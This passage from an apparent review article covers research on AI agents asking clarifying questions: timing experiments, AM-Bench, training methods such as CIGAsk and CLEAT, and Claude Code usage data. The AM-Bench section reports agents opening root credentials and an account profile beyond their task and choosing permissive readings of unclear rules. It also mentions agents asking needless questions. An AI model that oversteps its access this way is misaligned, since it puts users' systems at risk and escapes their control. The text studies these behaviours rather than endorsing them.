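Strong encouragement made Claude Sonnet 3.5 and Llama ask more questions about all issues, including complete ones. Only Claude Sonnet 4 made fewer errors of both kinds. The test was fairly easy because the summaries were visibly shorter and vaguer than the originals. A request like Alice's, which reads smoothly but omits one important detail, gives an agent much less evidence that something is missing. The test counted only questions asked within the first three turns, so it would have missed questions from an agent that discovered the gap later.

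### When the answer arrives

An agent that asks late may already have done work based on a wrong guess. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (Gulati, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that spends 30 actions on a quarterly report before it learns that the user meant fiscal quarters, not calendar ones.

One experiment measured the effect of timing alone by giving agents missing information at a fixed point instead of waiting for them to ask. It used 84 task variants with something missing, which a later message supplied, such as "By the way, please give me the result in CSV format." The message arrived after 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the number of actions the same model needed, on average, when its instructions were complete. For comparison, the experiment included runs in which the agent had everything from the start and runs in which it never got the missing information.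 There were more than 6,000 runs with four models.

The variants came from three benchmarks, which covered short tasks with online tools, office work at a simulated company, and software repair. The missing information could be the goal (what to deliver), an input (which data to use), a constraint (a rule or limit) or background context. The table gives the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded, where a case is one model on one task variant.

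| What was missing | Complete from the start | Supplied at 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% | Never supplied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal, tool tasks | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| Input, tool tasks | 0.57 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Goal, software | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 | 0.46 |
| Input, software | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
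| Constraint, software | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 | 0.56 |

In the tool tasks, an agent that learned its goal after 10% of the work did almost as well as one that knew it from the start. Most of the benefit of learning the goal was gone by 30%, and all of it by 70%. One task asked for data "in a format suitable for spreadsheet analysis". Without clarification, every model produced the wrong format. By the halfway point, two of the three models had built a procedure around that format and had to discard three to five actions when the clarification arrived.

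Gulati and colleagues conclude that clarifying missing inputs stays useful for longer, until about halfway through the task, because an agent can partly make up for missing inputs by exploring. For example, an agent that doesn't know which table holds the customer records can search the database for it. The difference at the halfway point is small, though, at 0.36 against 0.33.

The paper's software results contradict the abstract's stronger claim that supplying any kind of information after the midpoint leaves an agent worse off than never supplying it. Agents given the goal 90% of the way through a software task scored 0.71, against 0.46 without it, and they also scored higher with late inputs, constraints or context than without them. In the tool tasks, agents given inputs at 90% scored lower than those that never got them, 0.25 against 0.33, but that is a difference of about two cases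 out of 28. The office tasks add little evidence about timing, because agents seldom succeeded at them even with complete instructions.

Late answers may be more useful in software because an agent can go back and edit its code, as long as the final version passes the tests. Part of the difference is an artefact, because a fully informed model needed only one action for some software tasks. In those tasks the "10%" and "90%" messages both arrived at that action, which makes late answers look more useful than they are. Even so, an agent that realizes late in a programming task that it may have the wrong goal has little reason not to ask.

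In a separate test, three of the models could ask a simulated user questions at any time. Each ran 100 sessions of office tasks that lacked some information, with a prompt warning that critical details might be missing. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23%, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When they did ask, GPT-5.2's first question came on average 43% of the way through and Claude Sonnet 4.5's came 50% of the way through. If the tool tasks are a guide, that is late to ask about a missing goal. The CoinRun agent was similarly late, mostly asking for help after it had passed the coin.

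Gulati and colleagues describe GPT-5.2's rate of asking for clarification as over-asking. That is harsh, because they had removed something from every task, although some of the gaps were harmless. GPT-5.2 succeeded in 3% of sessions and Claude in 11%, but the models differ in too many other ways for this to show that GPT-5.2 asked too much.

### Rules that an agent does not suspect

Missing goals and inputs tend to become obvious because the agent can't finish the task properly without them, but missing rules don't. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the two kinds of omission by measuring separately whether an agent finished its task and whether it obeyed the rules.

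They adapted 48 computer tasks, such as setting permissions on a shared folder or reporting on a website's access logs. Each task had one complete set of instructions and six altered sets, in which the goal, context or constraints were ambiguous or missing. Each of five models attempted every version three times in each of four harnesses (the programs that supply a model with context and carry out its actions), for a total of 20,160 runs.

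The agents' questions went unanswered. To estimate the effect of answering them, the researchers replaced the result of each run that contained a question with the average result of the same model and harness on the complete version. "Success" in the table means finishing the task and obeying every rule.

| Instructions | Finished | Obeyed the rules | Success | Runs with a question | Estimated success with answers |
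|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | | |
| Ambiguous goal | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
| Missing goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 31.8% | 36.6% |
| Ambiguous context | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 11.7% | 34.4% |
| Missing context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 15.6% | 29.1% |
| Ambiguous constraints | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 5.8% | 36.8% |
| Missing constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 4.9% | 3.2% |

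Across the two kinds of unclear constraint, compliance fell by an average of 73 percentage points and completion by only 2. Answering the agents' questions would have raised compliance by an estimated 4.5 points, to 30.1%, so most violations would have remained.

In one task, agents had to create a storage bucket, a container for files. They created it whether or not their instructions mentioned the access rules, but those without the rules also opened an account profile and a packet of root credentials along the way. Not knowing which file to produce leaves an obvious gap in an agent's plan, but an agent that doesn't know a file is off limits can finish the task without encountering anything that prompts it to ask.

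The estimates support this explanation. When agents asked about missing constraints, about 65% of those runs would have succeeded with an answer. But they asked very rarely, so their questions reached only 4% of the failures that complete instructions would have prevented, compared with 37% for missing goals. Alice's assistant likewise had no reason to ask about the airport.

Lack of suspicion explains the results for ambiguous rules less well, because the agents could read a rule whose scope was unclear and still asked for clarification in only 5.8% of runs. In many of the other runs, they seem to have settled on a permissive reading. The 4.7% compliance figure for missing rules is a harsh measure, because it measures compliance with rules the agents had never seen. An agent might have guessed some of those rules, such as leaving root credentials alone, but could not have guessed others.

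The harness affected how often agents asked, sometimes more than the model did. DeepSeek's V4 Pro asked in 47% of the underspecified runs with one harness and 3% with another. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol asked more often with the second harness, in 19.4% of runs compared with 10.5%. So a developer can't assume a model that asks sensible questions in one product will do so in another. Huang and colleagues recommend that users with little time to write instructions start with what the agent may open and change, then state the result they want.

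### Training agents to ask

Ordinary training mostly rewards answers, so it gives a language model little incentive to ask questions. Prompting a model to ask more has limits, as Llama's needless questions showed. Several groups have therefore used reinforcement learning to teach models when to ask and what to ask about.

Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, introduce a method called CIGAsk, which they test on answering questions, not on agents that carry out tasks. A typical question asks for a company's "operating loss carryforward" when the table lists figures for both 2018 and 2019. The model may question a simulated user before it answers. Its reward has three parts:

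1. **Accuracy:** how closely the final answer matches the correct one.
2. **Informative replies:** 0.3 times the information gain from each reply.
3. **Choice of when to ask:** a bonus or penalty that depends on whether the original question was ambiguous.

The information gain here is a property of one actual reply, unlike the expected value that selection rules use. It is

log P(correct answer | conversation with the reply) − log P(correct answer | conversation without it)

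where a frozen copy of the model supplies the probabilities. If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 20% to 80%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.39, and the reward for that question is about 0.42. "Could you provide more context?" got a reply that merely repeated the request, so it would earn almost nothing. "Which period are you asking about?" got the year, which settled the answer.

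Freezing the copy keeps the standard the same throughout training. When the model being trained scored its own questions instead, it learned to ask about only 23% of ambiguous requests, and its answers were much less accurate.

The third part works as follows.

| | Model asks | Model does not ask |
|---|---|---|
| Request is ambiguous | +0.3 | −0.3 |
| Request is clear | −0.3 | 0 |

On questions about financial tables, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way asked for clarification on 87% of ambiguous requests and scored 0.795 out of 1 for accuracy. When the same model was trained only to imitate example conversations, without reinforcement learning, it never asked and scored 0.581. Both new rewards contributed. Without the bonus, the model asked about only 17% of ambiguous requests, and without the information reward, it still asked often but got less from the replies.

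The trained model also asked for clarification on 26% of clear requests. Only 16% of the requests in this dataset are ambiguous, so out of 100 requests it would question 14 of the 16 ambiguous ones and 22 of the 84 clear ones, making about three in five of its questions unnecessary. That share would be higher where ambiguity is rarer, as it is with edge cases. However, the model asked for clarification on less than 10% of general-knowledge questions from outside its training, so it had not learned to question everything.

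A question can also be relevant and still fail, because the user doesn't know the answer. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) addressed this with CLARITI, an 8-billion-parameter model that questions the user before a separate agent starts on a software issue. They first examined which missing details mattered most, and error messages came out on top, although the ranking was statistically uncertain. They then rewarded questions that:

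- were not already answered in the issue;
- were specific to that issue;
- had an answer in the full version of the issue, which stands in for what the user knows;
- asked about the kinds of detail that had mattered most.

A user can easily respond to "Share the stack trace" but probably not to "What is the middleware execution order?" The table shows how many of 250 shortened issues the agent solved with each source of questions.

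| Source of questions | Issues solved | Questions per issue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.4% | 0 |
| GPT-5 nano | 29.6% | 5.2 |
| GPT-5 | 35.6% | 5.1 |
| CLARITI | 36.8% | 3.0 |
| None, but with the full issue | 41.6% | 0 |

CLARITI matched GPT-5 while asking 41% fewer questions. Without the reward for answerable questions, its success rate fell to 24.4%, which the researchers attribute to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context. This explanation is incomplete at best. Even with the reward, users could answer only 37% of CLARITI's questions, and that share fell just slightly, to 34%, without it. GPT-5 nano's share was equally low, but its success rate was 29.6%.

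Asking too many questions can make an agent less successful as well as annoy its user. In *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) added a small helper model to an agent that handled shop and airline requests. The helper could question the customer after each action. An untrained helper asked 4.2 questions per task, and the agent's success rate fell slightly, from 15.4% without questions to 14.9%. After training with an information reward like CIGAsk's, the helper asked 1.3 questions per task and the success rate rose to 17.8%.

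Deng and colleagues also tried rewarding questions that another language model judged to be good. The success rate fell to 13.2%, lower than with no questions, so a question that a model rates highly isn't necessarily useful. The simulated customer in training had to withhold details unless the helper asked a specific question, because a more helpful customer would have let the helper earn its reward with vague questions.

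An informative reply may still not help the agent decide. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights on the same airline that arrive at different times. Asking about an arrival deadline would help the agent choose between them, but asking about airline preference would not.

CLEAT therefore trains on the outcome. From the same point in a conversation, it runs the task several times with a particular question and several times without it. The value of the question is

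average result after asking − average result after carrying on

CLEAT measures the value of a question by what the agent, at its current stage of training, does with the answer. The standard value-of-information calculation instead assumes that the system makes the best possible use of the answer. Under CLEAT, a question is worth nothing if the agent ignores the answer. Its value also falls if the agent learns to manage without asking, so CLEAT keeps re-estimating it during training. With a 4-billion-parameter model, CLEAT had the best average score in all ten test settings, and it beat the next best method on travel planning by 13.2 percentage points.

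All these methods learn from simulated users who know what they want and answer correctly. *Don't Guess, Just Ask* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 341 software projects, includes users who are harder to work with. Its three types of simulated user are based on real conversations between programmers and coding agents. Expert users give short, efficient answers, vague users keep the conversation going but reveal little, and some users change their requirements partway through. Clarification improved both the written requirements and the resulting software, but the models that were best at asking didn't always write the best requirements afterwards.

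None of this training targets the unsuspected rules in AM-Bench. CIGAsk needs someone to label which requests are ambiguous, and CLEAT compares only questions from a prepared list, so a rule that nobody thought of when preparing the training data would be missing from both.

### How often deployed agents ask

Anthropic has published figures from real use of Claude Code, its programming agent. According to TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls are to do with software engineering*, Claude pauses to ask for clarification more often than people interrupt it. It asks about twice as many questions on highly complex tasks as on simple ones. This increase is roughly what a developer would hope for, since a complex task leaves more room for misunderstanding and a wrong guess usually wastes more work.

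Darwin AI's *How much freedom do we give AI agents?*, a software vendor's summary of the same study, gives the reasons for these pauses. Claude paused to offer the user a choice between approaches in 35% of cases, to gather diagnostic information in 21%, and to clarify a vague request in only 13%. People most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context, which accounted for 32% of interruptions. In at least some of those cases, Claude had probably carried on without information it should have asked for.

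Counts of questions and interruptions miss the cases where an agent guessed wrong and nobody noticed. In AM-Bench, agents without the access rules finished their tasks as often as agents with them, so a user who checked only the finished work would have had no reason to interrupt. A developer could look for such cases by checking each recorded action against rules that the user confirms afterwards.
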